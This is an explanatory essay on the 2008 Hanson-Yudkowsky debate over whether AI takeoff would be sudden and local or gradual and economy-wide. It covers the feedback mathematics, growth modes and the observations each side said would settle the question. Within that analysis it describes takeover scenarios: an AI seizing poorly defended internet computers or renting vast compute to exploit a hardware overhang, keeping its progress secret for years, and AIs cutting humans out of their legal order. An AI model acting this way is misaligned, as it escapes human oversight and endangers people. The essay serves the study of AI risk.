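# What Yudkowsky and Hanson said in 2008 would show a sudden or a gradual AI takeoff

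## The 2008 debate and the terms needed to follow it

In the second half of 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about what would happen once machines could think roughly as well as people. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI system would probably at some point start improving itself and go within weeks from unimpressive to more powerful than the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He did expect machine intelligence to transform the economy quickly by historical standards, but through many firms and systems that copied, bought and sold one another's advances. "Takeoff" is the usual word for AI's passage from below-human to far-above-human ability. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a free ebook, is the main record of the argument.

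If one system can overtake everyone in a few weeks, its goals decide the future, and its builders get one attempt at giving it the right ones. If improvement instead spreads through the economy, insurance, liability, property law and competition, which Hanson wanted to rely on, have time to work.

### The exchange and its record

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and was a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he had founded, which later published the debate.

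Yudkowsky and Hanson first debated the subject on 23 June 2008, when each published a post about it. The main exchange began on 12 November, when Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to suddenly take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The two then took turns posting, often daily, until mid-December. Thousands of blog readers followed the debate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

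Much of the debate, oddly, is about disagreement itself. Both men accepted Robert Aumann's theorem that two ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's opinions cannot keep disagreeing, so their own stubborn disagreement embarrassed them. The statistician Haggstrom (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, thought this attention to disagreement mostly improved the discussion, though he found that Yudkowsky tended to obsess over it. It also helps anyone checking the predictions later, because each man kept trying to say exactly what he believed and where the belief came from.

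Two others wrote guest posts, Carl Shulman on 22 and 23 November and James Miller on 22 November. Both discussed whole-brain emulation, Hanson's favoured route to machine intelligence, in which engineers scan a particular human brain and run it as software. Hanson expected emulations to arrive before hand-written AI and to spread through the economy as cheap workers.

Shulman argued that even this route could end in a sudden takeoff. Once a project can run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than the engineer's wage, only computing hardware limits the size of its research staff. Let *s* be the research done so far, *h* the hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate *h* × *e*, and *e* rises with *s*. With little hardware, each improvement adds only a few researchers and diminishing returns may cancel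 the gain, but with a great deal of hardware, each improvement multiplies an enormous staff and growth becomes explosive. Hanson replied that a lead in making emulations gives nobody a special advantage in making them cheaper, since anyone with money can invest in research. Miller worried that once cheap emulations were in sight, governments would spend trillions racing each other to them and would neglect safety. Hanson answered that there need not be a race to win.

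The ebook is about 730 pages long and prints the posts with the contributors' comments underneath. The posts are mostly in date order, though the two from June come after several from November, and one of Hanson's is from 2010. One printed date must be wrong, because Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's argument is dated 10 November but quotes a post of 18 November. The editors added a transcript of a live debate the two held in June 2011, a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky, and a summary of the whole debate by Kaj Sotala. Haggstrom called the summary competent and fair but thought it added very little. It is also weaker evidence of what anyone predicted than the posts themselves, since it doesn't always distinguish quotation from paraphrase. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a LessWrong reference page by Dai and Crowley, also mentions a 2014 post by Hanson, which came too late for the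 book.

### Foom, takeoff and self-improvement

Yudkowsky called the event he expected "foom" or "hard takeoff", and on 1 December he explained what he meant. The AI's rise would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. It would end up so far ahead of everything else that it could quickly deliver technical advances that would take people decades.

Ten days later Yudkowsky loosened the time limit, writing that a foom that took two years would still support his argument. He reasoned that calendar time is the wrong measure. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in sequence in a week, about 10^17 in two years and about 10^19 in a century, so periods that feel very different to a person are fairly close together for a machine. Hanson pointed out that the difference still matters to the people watching, because if they noticed the AI after one year,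 they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

A hard takeoff, or foom, is AI's rise from below human level to far above it in a short time. In Yudkowsky's main account, this takes hours or weeks, with two years as the upper limit. A soft takeoff is a rise to the same level over years or decades, slowly enough for people and institutions to keep up.

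Hanson at one point took Yudkowsky to be claiming that an AI would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, in about a week. Yudkowsky said that did not sound right. He expected programmers to spend "some number of years" pushing an AI up to a critical point, with explosive growth only after that. Years of steady, human-driven progress would therefore not by themselves refute his view.

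Recursive self-improvement happens at the critical point. Yudkowsky defined it as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, the procedures it thinks with. In his example, programmers give an AI what looks like an ordinary programming job, writing a better method for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one in itself and approach the next job with a better memory. Humans have never done this. They invented farming, writing and science, which made later inventions easier, but their brains stayed much the same. Yudkowsky built his growth argument on that difference. Hanson agreed that the difference existed but doubted that it was large, because many new factors in history have sped up other factors without setting off an explosion.

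### Fast and local

How quickly ability rises is a separate question from who has it. In a local takeoff, a single system or project pulls far ahead of everyone else. In a global takeoff, many firms, people and systems speed up together and share the gains.

The second distinction, between a local and a global takeoff, came up early in the debate. On 16 November Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in an industry gets ahead of the rest, using lawnmowers and cell phones as examples. He said the gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when earlier wins help a firm win again. It narrows when information leaks, when firms share standards and when they need one another's inputs. Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's title and suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff". After Hanson reworded a sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added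 some of his own, chiefly how quickly a competitor's output becomes its next input. They largely agreed on what makes a takeoff local, but disagreed about which factors would dominate in AI.

A takeoff could be gradual or decentralized without being both, but the two properties are easy to confuse. Econlib (2013), in a notice of the ebook, combined them when it sided with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner". At the 2011 debate, Hanson gave an example of fast, decentralized improvement. If something one percent better turned up every day and everybody adopted it the same day, the whole field would improve nearly fortyfold in a year (1.01 multiplied by itself 365 times is about 38), and no team would be ahead of any other. If one group doubles its ability without outside help, the development is local, however long the doubling takes.

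Yudkowsky also separated the questions. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of people. A global foom frightened him too, because he thought the AIs would have no trouble agreeing to cut slow and unproductive humans out of their legal system.

The speed of a takeoff and how local it is are related. Asked in 2011 whether a shorter takeoff is more likely to be local, both men said yes, provided everything else keeps its old speed. Hanson insisted on this condition. A year is short in today's economy but very long in one that doubles every month, so locality depends on how fast the leader improves compared with how fast its ideas leak. Yudkowsky had made a similar point as a joke in 2008: "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Outsiders can buy in if the takeoff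 lasts long enough.

Yudkowsky remarked that most people who objected to his scenario objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson also doubted the speed. On 7 December he called the growth rate Yudkowsky proposed much faster than historical trends suggest, and said he found the mathematics behind it unpersuasive, but he wrote in the same post that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". His own forecast was a soft takeoff only by comparison with Yudkowsky's. Extrapolating from earlier jumps in economic growth, he thought the next one might take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to month.

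In his post of 18 November, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Neither estimate suggests certainty. In his printed reply, Yudkowsky credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good rather than himself, and did not dispute the figure Hanson had attributed to him.

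### What makes an observation a marker

An event can help settle a disagreement only if one side thought it more likely than the other did. The standard measure of this difference is the likelihood ratio, which is the event's probability if one view is true divided by its probability if the other is true. A marker is an observation that one side said to expect and that the other side's view makes less likely.

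On 3 December, Yudkowsky described a future with a large and varied population of AIs, each expert in its own field, rather than one AI that does everything people do. The AIs trade knowledge and even skills, they and their owners improve together, and the benefits spread through the whole economy. Yudkowsky said his analysis did not allow this future. He also said it was his best guess at what Hanson thought most likely for AI, and that he might be attacking a straw man. Four days later, Hanson sketched a similar future, in which developers mostly keep to common standards and share what their systems know, and the sector may grow very quickly while no project gets far ahead.

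Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a thriving trade in skills between different AIs has a 60% chance of appearing if Hanson is right and a 10% chance if Yudkowsky is. Seeing such a trade would then favour Hanson by a likelihood ratio of six to one. Someone who had given the sudden single AI a 10% chance should lower that to a little under 2%, and someone who had given it 1% should lower that to about 0.2%. They would still disagree, but both would have moved towards Hanson's view for the same reason.

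Many striking events fail this test. Both men thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, and both thought its effects would be almost without precedent, so neither a merely impressive AI nor a very fast-growing AI industry would favor one view over the other. Other events would be only weak evidence. For example, Hanson told Yudkowsky there was a probability of between a quarter and a half that his own historical series of growth rates would fail to continue, so a break in the pattern would count only slightly against him.

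Yudkowsky and Hanson stated some markers outright, though neither drew up a list of signs. The clearest are in Yudkowsky's post of 3 December, where he named things that "shouldn't happen, on my analysis". These were the shared economy of AIs and two paths that he expected an individual AI not to follow. Hanson also gave explicit figures for the next jump in growth.

Other markers have to be inferred from arguments whose authors never offered them as tests. Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, its general design, from its content, the detailed knowledge and skill it holds. He believed that a mind's abilities come mostly from its content, and he asked what evidence there was for "a dense sequence of powerful architectural AI insights". It seems fair to infer that a run of such insights, each making AI far more capable, would have supported Yudkowsky, and that progress through accumulating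 knowledge would have supported Hanson. But Hanson did not say how many insights it would take or how powerful they would have to be, so a reader who already knows how AI developed can easily set the threshold to suit their own view.

The risk is greater with Yudkowsky because of how he reasoned. Haggstrom observed that Hanson prefers to extend past trends, while Yudkowsky reasons from mechanisms to consequences that nobody has yet seen. A trend provides numbers, but Yudkowsky said that his view of intelligence supported only loose, qualitative conclusions. He could say that things should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time should halve. If a marker fails, the mistake is his if he stated it, but if others inferred it from his view, the mistake may be theirs.

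## Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff and the signs it predicts

Yudkowsky thought that in every burst of progress since life began, the process making the improvements had itself barely changed. An AI that rewrites itself would change that process, so he did not expect growth to keep following its old curves.

### The level that stays fixed

Yudkowsky first made the argument on 23 June 2008, in a post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky. Natural selection works by a rule that is roughly to mutate, recombine and reproduce, and it produced cats, whose anatomy is far more complicated than that rule. Cats do not improve natural selection in return. Only very rarely did a product of evolution change how evolution worked. His examples were cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, and he noted that biologists divide the history of life at such points.

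He saw the same pattern in human progress, in which discoveries built on one another while brains stayed much the same. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, could not rebuild their own brain to follow it. Yudkowsky called the unchanging part a "protected level". He compared progress to hopping between islands, where good islands tend to lie near better ones. The jumper finds them faster and faster but always has the same legs, whereas an AI that rewrote itself would also change the mind that makes the discoveries.

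Yudkowsky's argument allows for smaller speedups. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would double about every seven years, rather than the sixteen or so that was normal then. Such drugs would change the protected level only slightly. He objected to Hanson's forecast partly because it gave the same doubling time, about a month, whether the next invention was a drug or a superintelligence.

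Hanson answered the same day by treating the idea as a theory of history. If changes to the improving process matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them. He took five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals, and found that perhaps two were the kind of change Yudkowsky had singled out. Farming was a worse fit. It raised growth about as sharply as the arrival of humans had, yet it changed nobody's brain, and Hanson doubted that writing, which appeared at roughly the same time, had caused it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming as a major innovation. He valued it for leading to cities, specialists and writing.

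Hanson conceded that the fossil record is poor, but the evidence it does contain offers little support for Yudkowsky's case. That case depends mostly on the claim that self-rewriting has no precedent. Hanson objected to this too, arguing that the ability to change one's own workings does not bring the wisdom to change them usefully. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of weak AIs, which he compared to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. They disagreed about what happens once an AI can make useful changes to itself.

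### What feedback does to growth

Yudkowsky used a bond to explain the effect of feedback. Suppose the bond costs $100 and pays $10 a year in interest. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year and $20 after two. The total received is *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* is the time in years.

If an owner puts every payment into more bonds, the equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *my*, where *y* is the value of the holding, d*y*/d*t* is its rate of growth, and *m* is the interest rate. Growth is now proportional to size, and the solution is the compound interest curve, *y* = e^(*mt*), multiplied by the starting sum. After fifty years, the first owner has received $500 and the second has gained about $11,600.

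A single investment does not have this effect. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, describes a man earning $100,000 a year who buys one bond paying $500 a year and believes he has harnessed recursion. His total earnings rise by $100,500 a year, still in a straight line. They would grow faster than that only if later gains kept raising his earning power.

Feedback can also have a threshold. In another post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky used the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and the multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of these neutrons that go on to split another atom. The reactor first sustained its own reaction at *k* = 1.0006, which Yudkowsky compared with *k* = 0.9994.

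The two values of *k*, 0.9994 and 1.0006, differ by about 0.12%. After 10,000 generations, 1,000 neutrons would shrink to between two and three at *k* = 0.9994 (1,000 × 0.9994^10,000) and grow to about 403,000 at *k* = 1.0006.

How long this takes depends on the length of a generation, which *k* does not determine. Fermi's pile doubled its output every two minutes, so over the 28 minutes he ran it, output doubled fourteen times, rising about 16,000-fold. Yudkowsky pointed out that in a plutonium accident, output could double in a tenth of a second at the same *k*. Someone who knew that an AI had passed its threshold would therefore still not know whether the explosion would take hours or decades.

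For an AI, *k* would be the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, because a program can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. One reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* objected that the story shows a cycle producing a sudden change, which Hanson had never denied.

The analogy also implies more warning than Yudkowsky took from it. Fermi knew in advance at which setting the reaction would stop levelling off. Below the threshold, one improvement made by a programmer leads to 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total, including itself, which is two at *k* = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. Unless something raised *k* in a single jump, programmers would notice each of their improvements leading to more and more others before the AI could keep improving without them.

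In his last example, Yudkowsky supposes that chips double in speed every 18 months and that the engineers who design them, along with the rest of the economy, are software running on those chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months' work in 9 months and the next in 4.5. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, at which point the chips' speed is infinite.

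His equations lead to the same conclusion. With human engineers, chip speed is *s* = e^*t*, where *t* is calendar time in suitable units. With engineers who run on the chips, chip speed depends instead on *y*, the time they have experienced. Since *y* grows at the speed of the chips, d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*. The solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), goes to infinity on a definite date, *C*. If the engineers speed up continuously rather than in steps, that date arrives in about 26 months.

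Faster thinking would also shorten delays. Yudkowsky imagined chip progress stopping for ten years from 2020. If the engineers had been speeding up since 2008, they would be thinking 256 times as fast by then and would get through the ten years in two weeks.

The historical record of chip improvement can't show whether progress depends on calendar time or thinking time, because human engineers have always thought at the same speed. Yudkowsky chose thinking time because he thought that research causes better chips and the passing of years does not. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish that thinking speed is the only limit on how fast chip research can go. He assumed that robots and sensors would speed up too.

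He did not offer this as a forecast. Infinite speed is physically impossible, and he wrote that the chip scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". It also made researchers faster without making them smarter, and greater intelligence was the part that interested him. He did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations, because its progress would include jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, all magnified by feedback.

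### Flatline or foom

Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode. It would stall if it soon ran out of changes it could make, as the learning program Eurisko and self-optimising compilers had done. It would explode if each change made enough others possible. He saw only an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole" between these outcomes, where returns diminish at just the rate needed for the AI to advance at a pace people could follow.

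He thought history made a gradual takeoff even less likely. Evolution had improved brains at a steady or rising rate while working at constant strength, and unchanging brains had then produced exponential growth in technology. He could not see how such a process would continue at human speed once it fed back into itself. He did allow for "small conceivable loopholes". For example, all the growth curves might change drastically just beyond what anyone has seen, or intelligent designers of minds might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

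A simple case shows how narrow the gap is. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing later about growth equations of this kind, asks what happens if doubling a quantity more than doubles, or less than doubles, the speed of its growth. This can be written as d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*^*a*, where *a* is above 1 for increasing returns and below 1 for decreasing returns. The table gives the time a system takes to grow a millionfold if it starts at a rate of 10% a year.

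| Value of *a* | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 20,000 years |
| 0.9 | about 300 years |
| 1 | 138 years |
| 1.1 | 75 years |
| 1.5 | 20 years |

The extremes of the table resemble Yudkowsky's two outcomes. At *a* = 1.5, the first thousandfold increase takes more than nineteen years and the second takes about seven months. But the middle of the table changes smoothly, and a different starting rate would stretch or shrink every figure in it. In this equation the keyhole is a range of values. Whether that range is narrow depends on which values of *a* and *m* were likely, which can't be derived from the equation.

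Yudkowsky's better argument was about timescales. Computers run so much faster than people that a process going at computer speed would be unlikely to last for years. When a reader asked how he could call a soft takeoff unlikely if he couldn't predict the course of a hard one, he replied that it is hard to predict exactly where an asteroid will go, but easier to estimate the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. The comparison is fair, but astronomers also know a lot about the orbits that asteroids can have, and nobody had similar knowledge of self-improving AIs.

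Hanson replied on 4 December with a parody in which a company studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all fall into two classes. In the slow class, investors lose most of a million dollars, and in the fast class they soon make billions. The company therefore recommends itself as a great investment even if the fast class has only a 0.1% chance of being right. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, however many models show that they could. He did not deny that explosions happen, but he did not think "the mere ability to find models wherein an explosion happens" was much evidence about whether one will.

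Hanson added that growth theory is full of feedback loops. Better transport lets people trade over larger areas, which supports more specialists, including specialists in transport. Usually dozens of factors change together, several of them in loops, and overall growth is still ordinary exponential growth. For a foom, one loop would have to be far stronger than everything holding it back. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would never take off, but pointed to Microsoft and Google as evidence that rare successes happen. He also thought that many of the things that slow down an economy, such as poor incentives and regulation, would not affect a single mind. Hanson said that almost anything slows down as the easiest gains are taken first.

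Hanson had the stronger argument on the mathematics in this exchange. The equations show that strong enough feedback would change the curve drastically, but not whether an AI would have such feedback. The signs Yudkowsky said people would see therefore matter a great deal.

### Signs of an approaching foom

The most definite threshold Yudkowsky named is the point at which an AI can do AI theory, which takes more than being able to edit its own code. On 2 December he wrote that the AI must be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. An AI that could do this would understand the ideas behind its own design well enough to look for better ones. He expected the ability to appear when an AI's architecture was close to handling whatever humans can handle, though he admitted he did not much trust this intuition. He expected "the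 real FOOM" to happen then.

On 11 December Yudkowsky turned the threshold into an upper bound, saying that strong self-improvement would begin by the time an AI could write its own AI theory textbooks, and probably well before. This makes the marker more useful. If AI systems can do original AI theory as well as leading researchers and their abilities still rise gradually, that would count strongly against his account. But it is hard to tell when an AI has reached that level. A system could produce a decent new edition of a textbook by summarising other people's results, whereas Yudkowsky clearly meant the ability to find such results. He did not propose a way to distinguish the two.

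Sudden gains could also come from an overhang, a stock of unused resources that a system can start using all at once. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that it needs fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or it finds profitable work and legally rents a huge amount of computing power, using half of it to earn the rent.

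Yudkowsky guessed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make such an AI improve only ten times as fast, which would still cut fifty years of improvement to five. Every later improvement would also run on all the new hardware and so lead to more improvements. In the same way, adding uranium to a pile can push *k* above 1 even though the atoms behave as before. In human evolution, he wrote, brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

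He suspected that other overhangs already existed in 2008. Processors ran at two billion steps a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, so finding the right software could abruptly speed up advanced thought. People had also collected experimental data that they used inefficiently.

A large jump in ability soon after a system gains hardware or data, with no comparable new idea behind it, would be a sign of Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff. But if developers already run their systems on nearly all the hardware they can get, an AI would have little left to seize, and a gradual rise would be weaker evidence about whether he was right about self-improvement in general.

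The remaining sign is speed. Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to last hours or weeks, and two years at most. He roughly estimated that the AI would improve by two to six orders of magnitude between the critical point and the invention of nanotechnology, which he expected to give it vast physical power, and that more improvement would follow. Two to six orders of magnitude is about seven to twenty doublings, or one every 8 to 25 hours if they took a week and one every five to sixteen weeks if they took two years.

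The slower of these rates is no faster than the growth Hanson forecast for the world economy, which would double every week to month. The comparison is loose, because an AI's ability and the size of an economy are different quantities. Even so, to conclude that Yudkowsky was right, observers would need to know whether a single system accounted for the growth, as well as how fast it doubled.

### The paths he permitted and the paths he ruled out

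On 3 December Yudkowsky listed several paths that an AI might follow. In the one he feared most, programmers find tricks that work, without knowing why they work, and build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. Its *k* rises above 1, and it improves itself to the level of a very smart human. It comes to understand intelligence only at that point, and the really fast part of the foom follows.

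Yudkowsky hoped instead for programmers with deep insight, who would build an AI that changes itself only in ways it can prove safe. The need for proof would slow this AI down, but the programmers' insight would speed it up. He said this was the only way he could see to make an AI that reliably kept good values.

Yudkowsky also thought a smooth path was possible. In this scenario, programmers with partial insight build a mind that does many tasks well but cannot modify itself, let alone work on AI theory. People keep improving it fairly steadily, perhaps "even all the way up to average-human capability". The AI must either already be using huge amounts of hardware or gain little from more, since otherwise a larger computer might set off a foom. Yudkowsky thought this path less likely than the others, and wrote that it would count against him "to some degree".

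He then described what should not happen. An AI that improves itself by trial and error should not climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and stop there. He expected the slope to be very steep in that region, so a halt would be strange. Nor should an AI that mostly does not modify itself rise smoothly under its programmers' guidance to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, and then somewhat beyond, without ever understanding its own workings or exploding. (He ruled out an economy of specialised AIs that trade their skills as well, for separate reasons.)

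Yudkowsky allowed for smooth progress up to a point. Steady progress up to the level of the average human is mild evidence against him. The evidence gets stronger as progress continues, and steady progress well past the most capable people contradicts him. This is a better sign than most in the debate because he said in advance how much each outcome would count.

It assumes that one scale can measure both people and AIs. A system that is far better than any human at some tasks and worse than a child at others has no obvious place on that scale, and each side could choose the tasks that suit its case.

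Yudkowsky's list of excluded paths omits an AI that does much of its own improvement, understands AI research well, and still gets better at a pace people can follow. That would be the soft-takeoff keyhole, which he had called so unlikely that seeing it should count heavily against him.

### Changing the researchers' tools

A sign of strong feedback might be visible long before any foom. Readers had told Yudkowsky that chip progress was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he suggested testing how much the pace of the work changes when the tools change. He asked how much Intel would slow down in 2008 if its engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy their design.

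Yudkowsky guessed that very little would happen either way. Chip speeds might double every 17 or 19 months instead of every 18. He thought using computers was altogether different from running on them, because the engineers who run on their own chips would work 64 times as fast if they were given chips from six doublings ahead.

Jed Harris, a former Intel employee, disagreed in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He had worked in process engineering, which develops manufacturing methods, and had run its AI lab. He wrote that more computing power does bring faster progress, probably in a close to linear relationship. For example, engineers simulate a chip's physics to find the circuit paths that limit its speed, and better simulations let them leave less safety margin. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he'd had no idea that Intel depended so heavily on such simulations.

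When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Harris guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He was much less sure about manufacturing methods, which need physical experiments that faster computers would not speed up, so he conservatively assumed no gain there. Since manufacturing limits how many transistors fit on a chip, under that assumption Intel would produce more radical designs but not denser chips.

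Yudkowsky restated the test more generally. He said that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, and that intervening shows which version exists. The feedback is strong if much better or worse computers would change Intel's pace tremendously, but if they would change it by only a small fraction, something else is driving progress. Hanson asked where the line between "tremendous" and "fractional" lay, and said he could not see how to draw it in a realistic model.

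Yudkowsky's chip example suggests that a sudden takeoff depends on how strongly better tools speed up research. Suppose that making the tools *T* times better makes research *T*^*e* times faster. If the engineers themselves run on the chips they design, *e* is 1. For human engineers, Yudkowsky guessed that ten years of chip progress, which makes computers about a hundred times better, would make the doubling time 17 months instead of 18. That implies an *e* of about 0.012. If nothing else interferes, growth becomes infinite after about 26 months in the first case and about 175 years in the second, but over 175 years almost any diminishing return or physical limit would prevent that.

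The same measurement can be made for AI research by giving some researchers the best AI tools and others much older ones. It would have to cover the whole process, though, because a tool can speed up design hundreds of times without shortening the experiment needed to reach the final product, as Harris's estimate shows.

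## Hanson's case for a spread-out takeoff and the signs it predicts

Hanson, too, began with tools that people use to improve other tools. He said that the first kind of tool "aids" the second. Tools can form loops, where A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. If the loops are short and the aid is strong, a set of tools may improve very quickly for a while. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

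UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company, plans to spend millions on a set of tools that rapidly improve one another. It would keep the main improvements to itself, selling only a few minor patents, until its costs were low enough to undercut everyone in most industries.

Hanson asked what would make a plan like UberTool's credible. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would have to be doing something as important as the invention of animal brains or human brains. He said he would be suspicious if its managers talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really expected to take over the world wouldn't act like that. Hanson then asked why anyone who rejected UberTool's plan should believe in a small team of AIs, or a single AI, that did the same thing.

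### Thousands of small insights

Hanson's main objection to UberTool was that most tools need thousands of small insights, as well as a few key ones, to be effective. The small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. His real-life example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team had the key insights early but never came close to dominating an industry. A company that keeps its tools to itself therefore loses the users who would have improved them.

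In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008), Hanson explained why he expected this kind of progress to be smooth. A tractor can have thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one part makes the whole tractor only slightly better. An industry has more parts than a tractor, and the world economy has more still, so it should improve the most smoothly. Hanson noted that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, with no short burst that anyone could credit to a particular technology.

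Hanson applied the same reasoning to cities in a February 2010 post, which he and Yudkowsky reprint among the posts from 2008. The land in and around New York, about 2,770 square miles, was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006, not counting buildings. It is valuable mainly because people want to be near the other people there. Yet the city took shape around old technology, and nobody deeply understands why it works so well.

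Hanson then imagined geniuses who discover a mathematical theory of cities. They design a better city, earn trillions from it, use the money to improve the theory, and eventually build a war machine and enslave everyone else. Nobody fears this "city-ularity", he wrote, because a city works well mostly by "getting lots of details right". He thought minds were similar, with parts that depend on one another in so many ways that nobody could know enough to redesign a whole mind at once.

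The comparison makes Hanson's view of minds clear, but it is weak evidence for that view. Someone who thinks intelligence rests on a few deep principles will deny that minds are like cities. Programmers can also copy software, change it and find out the same day whether it works better, which nobody can do with New York. They can repeat this as often as their resources allow. Even if details matter most, these experiments could help a single project find them quickly.

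On 7 December Hanson put the question in terms of architecture and content. He imagined twenty deep insights into architecture, each of which doubles an AI's power and so helps it find the next. Together they would make the AI about a million times as powerful, which he said would still be "nowhere near enough". In actual AI research, he had seen people rearrange a few old architectural ideas in systems that badly lacked content.

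Yudkowsky replied four days later that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights, though he admitted he had not yet argued much for this on the blog. Hanson's example gives a rough scale for this sign. His view could accommodate one or two important discoveries in AI design, but not dozens in quick succession that each doubled what a system could do.

### Growth modes

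Hanson believed in gradual improvement, but he did not expect a slow future. He thought the world economy had grown at a roughly steady rate for very long periods, which he called growth modes, and had then suddenly switched to a much higher rate. The table gives the figures from his 2008 article.

| Growth mode | Time for the population or economy to double | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
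| Hunting, from about 2 million years ago | about 250,000 years | unknown |
| Farming, from about 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry, over the past few centuries | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next mode (forecast) | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

The hunting figure is based on population growth, from about 10,000 early humans to about four million over two million years, or between eight and nine doublings. Each switch to a new mode also took much less time than the old economy needed to double. Farming took over in a few thousand years and industry in a few centuries.

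The forecast of a doubling every week to month does not quite follow from the other rows. If an economy that doubles every 15 years sped up 60 to 250 times, it would double every three weeks to three months. The forecast's shorter times are closer to those in an earlier paper, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In the model he preferred, the world was still in the middle of a slow change from farming to industry, and industry's doubling time was 6.3 years rather than 15. If the next jump was as large as one of the previous three, which include the jump from growing animal brains to human hunters, output would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which jump it matched.

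Hanson's other estimates varied more. A simpler model in the same paper allowed anything from about 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a range of one month to four years. The abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, a later version of the longer paper, refers to a doubling time "measured in days, not years". A doubling time of two or three months would therefore not count against him. His main prediction was that growth would become dozens or hundreds of times faster across the whole economy.

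He was less sure when this would happen. Output had doubled about nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so another switch seemed overdue. When he compared these counts with the sixteen doublings of animal brain size before humans, he estimated that the switch would come around 2075. In another 1998 paper, whose abstract appears in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he reasoned from the supply of and demand for investment and estimated that it was about a century and a half away.

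Hanson was more specific about how much warning people would have. If the next switch were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin to double every year within three years of the first noticeable change. Within two more years it might grow a millionfold, which is twenty doublings, or about one every five weeks. Economists would see this in ordinary world economic statistics. The AI Yudkowsky described might barely affect those statistics before its sudden rise, so a few years of extraordinary growth shared by many firms would support Hanson's view.

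The historical evidence for growth modes is thin. Open Philanthropy credits Hanson with being the first to study output rather than population over such a long period. But most of his early output figures came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated them from population by assuming that consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. *A note on historical economic growth*, a later essay, points out that the fast growth since the Industrial Revolution could reflect either continuous acceleration or a new mode.

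Hanson tested a curve of continuous acceleration. Its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his models, and it predicted infinite output in 2004. But his models had more adjustable numbers, which usually makes a curve fit better. Even if he was right about the growth modes, he had only two or three jumps to predict the next one from.

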